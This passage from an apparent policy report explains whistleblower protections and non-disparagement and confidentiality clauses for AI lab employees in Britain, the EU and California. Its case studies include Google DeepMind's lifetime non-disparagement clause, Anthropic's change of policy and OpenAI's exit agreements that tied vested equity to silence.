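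The list changed on June 2, 2026, when an order altered some remits and added bodies, including the Security Industry Authority, which regulates private security, according to govukdiff's *Whistleblowing*, a log of updates to the official page. A lab employee should check the current list before reporting. The official guidance warns that she "must make sure" she has chosen the correct body, but under the Act she does not lose her protection for a reasonable mistake about a body's remit. The guidance also says she can tell her member of Parliament.

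The AI Security Institute tests frontier models and belongs to a government department, but it describes itself as a research organisation and was not on the November 2025 list. Unless ministers have added it since, an employee who contacts it on her own initiative must meet the same tests as one who contacts a newspaper, although choosing a competent government body would help to show that she acted reasonably. If her company has a procedure that authorises staff to take concerns to the institute, however, the Act treats a report made that way as a report to the employer.

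### Contracts and the new limits on NDAs

In Britain, a contract term is void "in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure. This applies to employment contracts and to settlements that workers sign when they leave. *‘Nice face of the devil’* (Breese, 2026) reports a lifetime non-disparagement agreement at Google DeepMind in London, to which the rule would apply. The rest of the agreement remains in force. An employee therefore has to work out whether her disclosure is protected before she can know whether her contract forbids it. For a disclosure to the press, she has to predict what a tribunal would find reasonable.

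In November 2026 the British government announced stricter limits on NDAs in cases of crime and harassment. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (2026), from January 2027 no NDA can stop victims of crime from speaking to anyone they choose, including the media. Confidentiality clauses in new agreements between workers and employers will also be void if they would stop someone from speaking about harassment they experienced or witnessed at work. The government plans further steps next year on harassment outside the workplace, including for freelancers. The announcement does not mention AI or reports about dangerous products.

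Two days after the announcement, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director who wrote a critical memoir about the company, gave the Orwell Lecture in London. She described how tech companies use NDAs and legal threats to silence employees and critics. *The Modern Memory Hole*, an article in Political Quarterly, recounts that she could not discuss her book directly because of a gagging order sought by Meta. The article argues that governments should strengthen protection for whistleblowers against tech companies, but does not propose a specific rule for AI.

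Ministers could extend the new limits on NDAs to people who work at AI companies. This would help most with disclosures to the press, where an employee now has to guess how a tribunal would judge her. It would add little for an engineer who reports a danger to her manager, because existing law already voids any term that forbids it. Crime victims will be free to speak to anybody, but that freedom would be too broad for AI staff if it extended to model weights or instructions for misuse, so a workable version would need to say what kinds of information it covers.

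The government is already reviewing the wider law. In *Whistleblowing* (2026), a consultation that opened on October 12, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade asks for views on the whole British framework and on paying people who report economic crime.

### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law. It protects people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work, including employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, former staff and job applicants. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation because of their connection to the whistleblower. British law does not cover most job applicants.

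The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and fell within the directive's scope, which is a list of fields of EU law such as product safety, data protection and public health. A "breach" can be an unlawful act or one that defeats the purpose of the rules, so a company that finds a way round a safety requirement may still have committed one. But the directive does not protect someone who reports a danger unconnected to any EU rule.

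Companies with 50 or more workers must generally have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. An employee may also report to an external authority without trying the company first. This is simpler than the British system in one respect, since she does not have to separately justify reporting externally.

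The employee may disclose a breach publicly in two situations. In the first, she has already reported it to an authority, whether or not she reported it internally beforehand, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. In the second, she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting it to an authority would bring retaliation or probably achieve nothing, for instance because the authority is colluding with the company.

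Employees cannot waive these rights by contract. If an employee needs to include trade secrets to reveal a breach, and meets the directive's other conditions, her disclosure is lawful. If she then suffers harm at work and shows that she made a report, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason.

### Breaches of the AI Act

Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies the directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The article took effect on August 2, 2026. Before then, someone who reported a breach of the Act could rely on the directive only if the facts also fell within another field the directive covered, such as data protection. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to delay the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but the proposal did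 not change the date for Article 87.

For frontier labs, the most important duties concern general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Its developer must evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties are broad enough that a release that breaks no rule in California may breach the duty to mitigate. An employee who reports such a release is then reporting a breach of law, not only a danger.

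The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025. It accepts reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act from people with a professional connection to a model developer. They can write in any official EU language and remain anonymous. The office can ask them further questions through a secure inbox. The directive gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as those who report to national authorities. In its first eight months, though, the tool could offer confidentiality to people the law did not yet protect from retaliation.

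### One release in three cities

Suppose a lab is about to release a model that could help criminals shut down hospital computers, and patients could die as a result. The company has followed its published safety framework, described its test results truthfully, and broken no American or British law. This is realistic in Britain, where the AI minister, quoted in ITPro's *Reports*, was still saying only that the government would consider compulsory testing before release if it proved necessary.

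An engineer in each of the company's offices wants to warn someone. The table shows what whistleblower statutes would do for her.

| Whom she tells | London | Dublin | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| A public authority | Protected if she reasonably believes that the matter is within a prescribed person's remit | Protected if she chooses a suitable authority, including the AI Office for a suspected breach of the AI Act | Not protected |
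| A journalist | Protected only if she meets the tests for wider disclosure | Protected only if she meets the conditions for public disclosure | Not protected |

The San Francisco engineer has no breach of American law to report under section 1102.5. SB 53 does not protect her either, even if she is a covered employee, because humans would direct the attacks, which puts the risk outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. If the model could carry out the attacks without meaningful human oversight, and more than 50 people might die in one incident, SB 53 would protect a covered employee who reported the risk to her manager or the Attorney General.

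The Dublin engineer is protected partly because Ireland went further than the directive required. Its Protected Disclosures Act 2014, which parliament amended in 2022 to implement the directive, lets workers report danger to any individual's health or safety. If she does not know which authority to approach, she can go to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, who passes reports to a suitable body. In a member state that adopted only the directive's minimum, she would have to connect the danger to a breach of EU law. She could probably do so in this case, because the AI Act's voluntary code of practice lists offensive cyber capabilities as a systemic risk.

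Employees who report the same EU breach have different protection in London and San Francisco. The London engineer can rely on the breach when she tells her manager, because British law covers breaches of foreign law. If she sends the evidence to the AI Office, she must meet the tests for wider disclosure, because British law treats the AI Office as an outside recipient. Her colleague in San Francisco cannot rely on the breach under section 1102.5, which covers only violations of federal, state and local rules.

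Which disclosures the law protects generally depends on where an employee works, not on where the company has its headquarters. All three engineers could therefore ask the company's lawyers the same question and receive different but correct answers. Colleagues who compare notes, or rely on a global handbook that describes only one country's law, could easily get the wrong answer. British employment rights apply even if a London contract says that Californian law governs it. But an engineer who transfers from London to San Francisco could keep the same job and manager and lose her protection for the same warning.

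## What do confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses forbid?

Much of what a lab employee might want to say in public falls outside the whistleblower statutes. Whether she may say it then depends mainly on her contract, particularly its confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses.

A former researcher can breach either clause without breaching the other. If she posts her old employer's unpublished test results, she breaches a confidentiality clause, even if the results make the company look good. Writing that the safety framework on the company's website is feeble reveals nothing confidential, but it breaches a non-disparagement clause.

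### Scope, duration and penalties

A typical confidentiality clause covers everything non-public that an employee learns through her work. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such a clause. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court declined to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they would have kept a former trading firm employee out of his profession.

Disparagement is a vaguer term. Some contracts limit it to false or malicious statements, while others include any remark that could harm the company's reputation. Truth is a defence to defamation, but usually not to breach of contract unless the contract says so. An accurate warning that a company's model is dangerous could therefore breach a non-disparagement clause.

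Confidentiality clauses normally still apply after an employee leaves, but they usually stop covering information once it becomes public through no fault of hers. Unless the contract sets an end date, a non-disparagement clause bars her from criticizing the company for the rest of her life, including over products it develops after she leaves.

While she still works there, the simplest way for the company to punish a breach is to fire her. After she leaves, it can ask a court or a private arbitrator to order her to stop, sue her for its losses, or demand back whatever it paid her to sign. Under OpenAI's old exit terms, former employees could also lose vested equity. Because damage to a reputation is hard to value in money, some agreements fix a sum in advance. The separation agreement that Sarah Wynn-Williams signed with Facebook, now Meta, in 2017 set damages at $50,000 for each material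 violation. When her memoir came out in March 2025, an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting it, based on her contract rather than the book's accuracy.

### How a carve-out works

A carve-out exempts some disclosures from the ban, but the contract still forbids the rest, so employees have to read both the ban and the carve-out to know what the contract forbids. For many agreements, California prescribes a carve-out that begins "Nothing in this agreement prevents you from discussing or disclosing information about unlawful acts" in the workplace. It doesn't specify a recipient, so it covers talking to a reporter as well as complaining to an agency.

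Other carve-outs cover only reports of lawbreaking to government bodies. A researcher whose contract has this kind of carve-out may tell the Attorney General that her company has broken its safety framework, but the contract still forbids her to tell a newspaper. It also forbids her to tell anyone outside the company about a danger that involves no lawbreaking, unless a statute overrides it.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives employers a reason to include another carve-out. Any agreement with a worker about confidential information is supposed to mention the Act's immunity for confidential reports, or point to a policy that explains it. If the employer leaves this out and later sues that worker under the Act, it cannot recover punitive damages or its lawyers' fees. It can still pursue the rest of its claim, and the worker still has immunity, although she may not know it.

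The least informative carve-out permits any disclosure that the law permits. This wording is accurate and may keep a court from striking down the clause, but an employee who does not already know the law cannot tell from it what they may disclose.

### What American law limits

The SEC's Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, forbids "any action to impede" a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to prevent such contact. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000. It had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without its lawyers' approval. The SEC penalised KBR for the wording of the warning, although it knew of nobody the warning had silenced.

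Later penalties were much larger. The investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million in 2023, and a J.P. Morgan subsidiary paid $18 million in January 2024 over agreements it had asked clients to sign. The SEC penalised D. E. Shaw even though the firm had told its staff in 2017 that they were free to talk to regulators. It took the firm years longer to correct all of its agreements. Privately held companies can be penalised too. Monolith Resources, an energy company, paid $225,000 in 2023 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up any whistleblower award.

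The rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. A contract can comply with it and still forbid a former employee from telling a newspaper that a model is dangerous. She also cannot sue the company under the rule, because only the SEC can enforce it.

In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the main federal law on collective action by workers, ruled against a Michigan hospital that had permanently furloughed eleven workers. The hospital had offered them severance pay if they promised not to disparage it or reveal the agreement's terms. The board held that merely offering such a broad agreement was unlawful, because the hospital was asking the workers to give up their right to act together over their working conditions.

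That decision is now vulnerable. A federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital in 2024 but declined to endorse the board's new test. In February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance based on a broad reading of the decision, and most of the members who decided the case have since left. A new majority could well overrule it, so anyone relying on it should first check that it still stands.

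Even if fully applied, *McLaren Macomb* would do little for many lab employees. The statute it applies excludes supervisors and managers, and it protects talk about pay and conditions more readily than talk about products. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a labour dispute, had handed out leaflets attacking their station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. The same reasoning could leave an engineer unprotected if she publicly calls her employer's model dangerous.

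California limits these clauses mainly through section 12964.5 of its Government Code, which lawmakers broadened in an expansion that took effect in 2022. An employer may not use a non-disparagement term to stop employees from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, whether the term is a condition of the job or part of a separation agreement. The employer must also tell a departing employee that she may consult a lawyer and give her at least five business days to do so. The section exempts some negotiated settlements, and it lets companies protect trade secrets and any confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts.

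The phrase "in the workplace" makes it unclear whether the statute covers a lab employee's safety concerns. The statute gives harassment and discrimination as examples but extends to any conduct that she has reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. A false public statement by the lab about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 prohibits, might qualify, but a court might decide that the legislature meant to cover only how employers treat their staff. If the statute does apply, the employee's contract cannot stop her from telling a reporter, but section 1102.5 of the Labor Code still will not protect her job if she does. A former employee would benefit more, because the contract was the bigger threat to her.

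SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting to the recipients it lists. Section 1102.5 similarly forbids company rules against reporting lawbreaking to the government. None of these American rules, except possibly *McLaren Macomb*, helps a former employee who wants to warn the public about a danger that breaks no law, though the Right to Warn letter asked for something close to that.

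### Why an unenforceable clause still silences people

An employee who reads that she may never criticise the company will probably believe it. Research on noncompete agreements has found that many workers think they are bound by terms that no court would enforce. The employee could ask a lawyer, but she wouldn't think of paying for advice unless she already suspected a problem with the clause.

Even an expert may not be able to give an employee a firm answer. In *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex employees*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion responding to the 2024 revelations, one contributor argued that OpenAI's lifelong ban on criticism was "completely unenforceable". The contributor reasoned that contract law generally does not allow surprises, or new terms without a new promise in return, and that nobody would expect a "general release" to contain a lifelong ban. The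 argument is plausible, but the contributor added two caveats and had not seen the contracts. Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement existed was a breach, so people who had seen the contracts could hardly discuss them.

Doubt about whether the company would sue can be enough to keep a former employee quiet, even if she is certain she would win. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance of a lawsuit and that defending herself would cost $400,000. Speaking would then cost her $20,000 on average and earn her nothing. She would bear that cost alone, though the public might gain a great deal from what she has to say.

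A company risks little by drafting these clauses too broadly. If nobody speaks, it never has to sue, and no judge examines the clause. If a case does reach court, the judge may strike out only the part that goes too far, as British law does with terms that would prevent a protected disclosure. The SEC's rule is unusual because it penalises the wording itself, which gives a company a reason to fix its contracts before anyone challenges them.

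### The dispute at Google DeepMind

In autumn 2026, staff at Google DeepMind in London began to object to a clause of this kind. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had joined the lab in May 2023 and worked on making electricity grids more efficient. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes how she came to oppose Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with Israel, and then an April 2026 agreement that let the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".

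Before resigning, Liguori asked to discuss Nimbus in a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She and more than 600 other employees also petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, against the Pentagon deal, without success. She resigned on October 20 and criticised the company publicly, although she had signed a lifetime non-disparagement agreement. Newspapers had already reported on both contracts, so she could make much of her case without revealing secrets. The non-disparagement agreement was the only contractual obstacle to making that part of her case.

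She had been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but she told Breese that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". She went ahead before Google had said anything about enforcement. In Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), she urged others to speak too, arguing that the limits employees perceive are not the real ones. She has so far been largely right about Google's former staff. As general advice it is risky, since the three researchers whom OpenAI fired that same autumn did run into a real limit.

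Her departure prompted colleagues to check their own contracts, and they found similar clauses. Dozens took part in an internal discussion, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind*, and some of them brought up George Orwell's *1984*. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many had signed the clause as a condition of employment. Some of the people who build frontier models apparently didn't know, or had forgotten, that they were under a lifelong ban on criticism. Nobody has counted them, and Google has not disclosed how many employees have the clause.

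The Washington Post first reported on November 3 that some of Google's London staff had contracts that barred them from criticising the company even after they left. According to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), the Post's reporters had reviewed one employment contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation. The two employees said the restriction discouraged public discussion of AI's risks at a time when the technology was changing fast.

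A Google executive told British staff that the company does not enforce the restriction against former employees. A spokesperson said that Google had recently removed the part of its contracts for new hires that extended the ban beyond the end of the job. The company also pointed to its internal channels for safety concerns. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes the spokesperson's statement to the Post: "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility."

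The staff want Google to delete the clause from existing contracts as well. "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people," one of them told the Post. The clause does seem to have that effect, though Google may not have intended it, because lawyers often copy standard terms without thinking much about them.

They also have good legal reasons to want more than an assurance. English courts can hold a company to a promise not to enforce a contract if someone has relied on it, so the executive's assurance gives some protection. But a former employee facing a claim would have to prove what the executive said and that it covered her remarks. A company can also often withdraw such a promise for the future by giving reasonable notice, and Google's next general counsel may decide to do so. A written amendment would avoid these problems, and people who never heard the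 assurance, perhaps because they left years ago, could read it.

The assurance also doesn't help current Google employees. The ban still applies to them until they leave, and apparently to new hires as well, because Google removed only the part that applies after employment ends.

Google could easily amend the old contracts by sending each employee a short signed release, which employees seem to have little reason to refuse. Deleting the clause would lose the company nothing if it never intends to use it against former employees, but staff are right not to rely on the assurance if Google wants to keep the clause for some future critic.

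Even if the clause were deleted entirely, researchers would not be free to publish what they know, because unpublished findings would stay confidential. A researcher who wanted to reveal a failed safety test would still need British whistleblower law to override her duty of confidence. The A.V. Club nonetheless calls the clause an NDA and describes it as stopping researchers from sharing what they know about AI's dangers.

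### Anthropic's change of policy

In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity, but had come to think that using them routinely conflicted with its mission and had been removing them from its standard agreements since June 1. He added that people who had already signed were free to say that they had, and that the company would not enforce the terms against those who wanted to raise safety concerns about Anthropic.

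This assurance also covered old contracts, but it was narrower than Google's in one way, because it applied only to safety. A former employee who wanted to criticize Anthropic's lobbying or military work would have had to decide whether that was a safety concern, and the company's lawyers might have disagreed. Anthropic's assurance was better than Google's in another way, because McCandlish put it in writing where anyone could read and cite it.

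In October 2024 Anthropic added a commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. The company promised that any non-disparagement clause it offered would not stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. Disclosure matters because outsiders who know that a former employee signed such a clause can avoid taking her silence as a sign that she has no concerns. But a policy is weaker than a contract, since a company can usually change its policy without the consent of people who relied on it.

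### How much secrecy do AI companies need?

Companies have good reasons for confidentiality. A frontier model's weights are expensive to produce but cheap to copy, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. Training methods are valuable to competitors. Details of how to defeat a safeguard can help attackers until the company fixes the flaw, so even an employee who cares only about safety has a reason to keep those details secret.

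Internal debate needs some privacy too. A tester who expects her draft memo to appear in a newspaper may soften it, or raise her concerns by phone to avoid leaving a record. This would hurt the safety team most, since its job is to write down alarming things that may turn out to be wrong.

These arguments are strongest for model weights, security details and unreleased methods. They are much weaker for the finding that a model already on sale failed a test, and weaker still for evidence that the company lied about the result. They don't justify a clause that treats all of these alike, because it also protects a lot of information that has little to do with security or competition.

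The reasons for confidentiality give little support to non-disparagement clauses. An employee who criticises her company on the basis of its own press releases reveals no secrets and weakens no safeguards, and the confidentiality clause would already forbid her to reveal a secret. The need for candid debate is a slightly better reason, since people may speak more freely if they know that a colleague will not later attack them by name. But what colleagues say in meetings is normally confidential already, and a promise not to attack them would not need to cover the company's products or its chief executive.

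A better argument for employers is that the public gives extra weight to a former insider's criticism, while the company may be unable to answer it without exposing confidential information. That is a real disadvantage, but the former employee has a worse one, because the company can release its own test results to defend itself and she may not release them to support her claim. The company can also sue for defamation if what she says is false and damaging.

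A non-disparagement clause makes most sense as part of the settlement of a dispute. Both sides may want to stop arguing in public, and an employee with a lawyer can trade her silence for money and the same promise from the company. By contrast, an employee who signs a lifelong ban to get a job gives up the right to criticise conduct that has not happened yet. Google has dropped that ban for new hires but kept their duty of confidentiality, so it evidently does not think it needs the ban to protect its secrets.

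## How did OpenAI tie silence to equity?

A company usually has to go to a court or an arbitrator to enforce a non-disparagement clause. Until May 2024, OpenAI could pressure departing employees without going to either, because it controlled the equity that made up much of their pay.

### Profit units and tender offers

OpenAI paid many of its staff more in profit participation units than in salary. These units entitled holders to a share of any future profits. They normally vested over four years, a quarter on the first anniversary of the grant and the rest in monthly instalments. Vox, which broke the story of the exit agreements, reported that employees tended to regard vested units as theirs, like salary already received.

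Vested units were hard to sell. An employee of a listed company such as Google can sell vested shares on the stock market, but OpenAI treats any transfer of its equity without its written consent as void. Staff therefore had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets holders sell some of their units to approved investors. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) lists three rounds, in mid-2021, in spring 2023 and from November 2023 to March 2024. Former employees typically sold months after current staff. In at least two rounds they could sell only $2 million each, while current staff could sell $10 million.

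Suppose an engineer leaves with vested units worth $2 million. If OpenAI cancels them, she loses $2 million. If it instead excludes her from every tender offer, she keeps the units but gets money for them only if OpenAI lists its shares, pays out profits or reverses the exclusion. In early 2024 no listing was expected, and the first page of the agreement governing the units warned that the company "may never make a profit". Exclusion could therefore cost her as much as cancellation, and OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had taken nothing back.

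### What departing staff had to sign

In an exit letter that Vox later published, OpenAI (2024) told a departing employee that anyone with vested units had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep them. The release itself lapsed if the employee did not sign it within seven days. It contained four main terms:

- The employee gave up almost all legal claims against OpenAI over past events, including claims of whistleblowing and retaliation.
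- She agreed to keep the terms secret forever from everyone except her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family.
- She agreed not to make disparaging statements to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The ban had no end date and also protected the company's officers and investors.
- If OpenAI established that she had broken the agreement, it could recover her equity and its legal costs.

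In return, she kept the units she had already earned. Employers often offer severance pay for promises like these, and an employee who declines is no worse off, but an OpenAI employee who refused this agreement stood to lose money she already thought of as hers. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

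The agreement required a signature within seven days, which is not long to find a lawyer who understands both employment law and an unusual form of equity. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative repeated the deadline. A second employee, who wanted two more weeks, was told that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". The deadline may well have been legal, since a week normally contains the five business days that California requires.

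Vox reported that most former employees gave in and signed. One man refused and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new documents, threatening instead to exclude him from future tender offers if he did not sign.

### What the equity agreement allowed

OpenAI's power over the units came from a contract with the people who held them, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). Aestas was the company that handled employees' equity. Four of the contract's terms mattered to anyone who left:

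1. If a former employee did not sign a general release within 60 days, her units fell to zero.
2. OpenAI could remove a holder and cancel her vested units if it had cause, or if it decided in good faith that her continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests.
3. It could buy out a former employee at any time, at fair market value, whether or not she wanted to sell.
4. It could decide who took part in a tender offer, how many units they could sell and at what price.

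Vox described the second power as covering any employee whom OpenAI dismissed, but under the text, dismissal alone was not enough. The phrase "materially adverse" is vague, though, and OpenAI might have tried to apply it to an outspoken employee who had done nothing wrong.

The third power frightened people for a different reason, which was that OpenAI might be able to buy them out for nothing. Some employees asked about this because they had sent the US tax authority documents that put the fair market value of their units at $0 when OpenAI granted them. The company probably could not do so, because a unit's value when granted is a poor guide to its value years later. OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at $0. But even a buyout at a fair price could have cost a former employee a lot. Investors valued the company at over $80 billion in early 2024 and at $157 billion that October,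 so someone bought out at the lower valuation would have missed a near doubling.

### What employees could learn, and when

Employees had accepted the 60-day condition in the paperwork they signed on joining. Those who spoke to Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter, had given it little thought. Reading it closely would not have helped much, because it did not mention criticism of the company and a general release ordinarily just gives up legal claims. But the condition let OpenAI insist on a release "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". Staff learned what OpenAI considered acceptable when they resigned, and had a week to decide whether to sign.

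Given this history, it is unclear whether a court would have enforced the agreement. OpenAI could have argued that the units always depended on a release, so employees had never earned them unconditionally. An employee could have replied that her agreement to give up claims did not cover her right to criticise the company. Nobody seems to have tested either argument before a judge.

The secrecy term kept former employees from warning colleagues who were thinking about leaving. Jacob Hilton, who later signed the Right to Warn letter, had left OpenAI more than a year before the story broke. On May 24, 2024, the day after OpenAI told former staff that it was releasing them from their non-disparagement agreements, he posted that he had signed a secret one. He wrote in the post, which Fortune (2024) reproduced, that he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity".

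### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign the agreement. He wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity he gave up was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. AIWI estimates that it was worth about $2 million, which would have left the family with roughly $350,000.

Kokotajlo refused to sign because he wanted to keep his "ability to criticize the company in the future", though he was not yet sure what he would want to say. He still could not disclose everything he knew, because the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining remained in force.

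Other people in the discussion found it hard to believe that employees could lose vested equity. One suggested that he must mean unvested units, which people normally lose when they quit, but later added a correction and called OpenAI's terms "unusually brutal". These people followed AI companies closely, and some had worked with OpenAI, so an ordinary job applicant was unlikely to know about the terms.

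### The apology and the reversal

On May 18, 2024, the day after Vox published its first report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted an apology. He wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He added that the cancellation term should never have been in any document, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the term dated from 2019 and that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier, around the time Kokotajlo resigned.

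On May 22 Vox published the documents. Altman's signature appears three times at the end of the 2023 agreement, which contains the cancellation terms. His signatures do not prove that he knew about those terms, since chief executives sign many long contracts without reading them closely. It is harder to believe that nobody senior knew, because Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president in charge of personnel, had signed the exit letter, and the 60-day condition appears in one plain sentence there. The name of Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, was on the release. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether Altman's apology contradicted the documents he had signed.

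The next day, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Kokotajlo should therefore have kept his equity. The company also dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", as Quartz quoted it. In a mutual provision, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. OpenAI did not say how many people had one.

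OpenAI has said it never took back vested equity, and no known case contradicts this. But that is weak evidence that the threat did no harm, because if everyone signs, the company has nobody to punish. A threat that worked on everyone would leave the same record as one OpenAI never meant to carry out. The people who could best show the threat's effect are those who signed and stayed quiet, and until May 2024 they were not allowed to explain why.

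### What remained unclear

OpenAI's first promises covered the cancellation of equity but left questions about tender offers largely unresolved. In late May, a former employee asked OpenAI whether it would ever exclude people from a sale or force them to sell. He had received no answer when CNBC reported his questions on June 11. OpenAI told CNBC that it had offered all eligible current and former employees the same price in the past, regardless of what they had signed, and that it did not expect this to change. However, the exit papers let OpenAI decide who was eligible.

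Later in June OpenAI answered most of his questions. CNBC (2024) obtained a document in which the company promised current and former staff the same sales limit, allowed people who now worked for competitors to sell, and said it would not enforce any term that forced holders to sell at fair market value. Current staff would still come first if holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy.

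The exception mattered in the next sale. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*, reported that about 400 people could sell units to the Japanese investor SoftBank that December, up to $10 million each. They were eligible to sell $2 billion in total, but SoftBank had agreed to buy only $1.6 billion. Current staff could sell the full $10 million, while OpenAI guaranteed former staff only $2 million, the same as their old limit. Former staff could sell more if enough people sold less than they were allowed to. Current staff had priority whether or not someone had criticised the company, so the rule gave OpenAI much less leverage over what people said than the earlier threat.

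Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people it released from the agreements. AIWI repeats an estimate from LessWrong that the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, only five of whom had publicly confirmed their release. OpenAI may have released many more, because most people have no reason to announce it. With so few public confirmations, an outsider usually has to ask a former employee whether they are free to speak.

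OpenAI's equity has changed since then. In October 2025, OpenAI signed an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) under which its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. Former employees who want to know what OpenAI can do with their holdings would therefore need to read their current equity documents rather than rely on the 2023 agreement.

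### The complaint to the SEC

On July 1, 2024, one or more whistleblowers wrote to the SEC about a formal complaint against OpenAI. Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024) describes two of the allegations, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and that they had to give up any government whistleblower award. Either term could breach Rule 21F-17, which forbids companies from impeding reports to the SEC. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) adds that the whistleblowers wanted a fine for each improper agreement.

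The exit release gives the first allegation limited support. One paragraph forbade former employees to disclose proprietary information without the chief operating officer's written consent, but two others allowed them to communicate with government agencies. A lawyer would probably conclude that they could contact the SEC without consent, but someone who read only the confidentiality paragraph could easily have thought they needed it. The complaint may also have concerned other contracts, including those that staff signed when they joined.

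The second allegation fits the release better. An employee who took part in an agency's investigation gave up any "monetary or other recovery from OpenAI". The SEC pays whistleblower awards from its own fund, so this wording might not cover them. But few departing engineers would know about the fund, and those who assumed they had lost any award had less reason to report.

The SEC told Reuters that it does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists. No outcome of the complaint appears to be public. This does not mean the SEC cleared OpenAI, because it can close an inquiry without announcing it.

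Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) took up the matter too, writing to Altman on August 1 to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and how many SEC investigations it had faced since the start of 2023. He also asked how many employees had sought to disclose information to federal authorities in that time, and whether the company had let them. Employees who think they need permission to contact a regulator misunderstand their rights, so a full answer would have been rare evidence of what lab staff believe about the law.

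An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024), said company policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any government agency. She also said OpenAI had voided non-disparagement terms for "all current and former employees" in May, although its statement at the time had excluded mutual terms. Senator Grassley's staff had asked for the employment agreements twice in July, and his spokesperson said OpenAI had not yet provided them.

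### Do other AI companies have similar terms?

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly documented another frontier AI company making vested equity depend on a promise not to criticise the company. Piper wrote in 2024 that the other leading labs had no such policy, and Anthropic has denied ever having one. Google and Meta would find OpenAI's second threat harder to copy, because their employees can sell vested shares on the stock market without waiting for an invitation.

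Privately held labs may well have some of the same tools. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies "generally leave themselves a lot of discretion" over buying back equity. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise did not change the law that had allowed it to propose the terms, so another lab could propose similar ones. The lack of documented cases offers limited reassurance, because OpenAI's cancellation term existed for about five years before the public heard of it.

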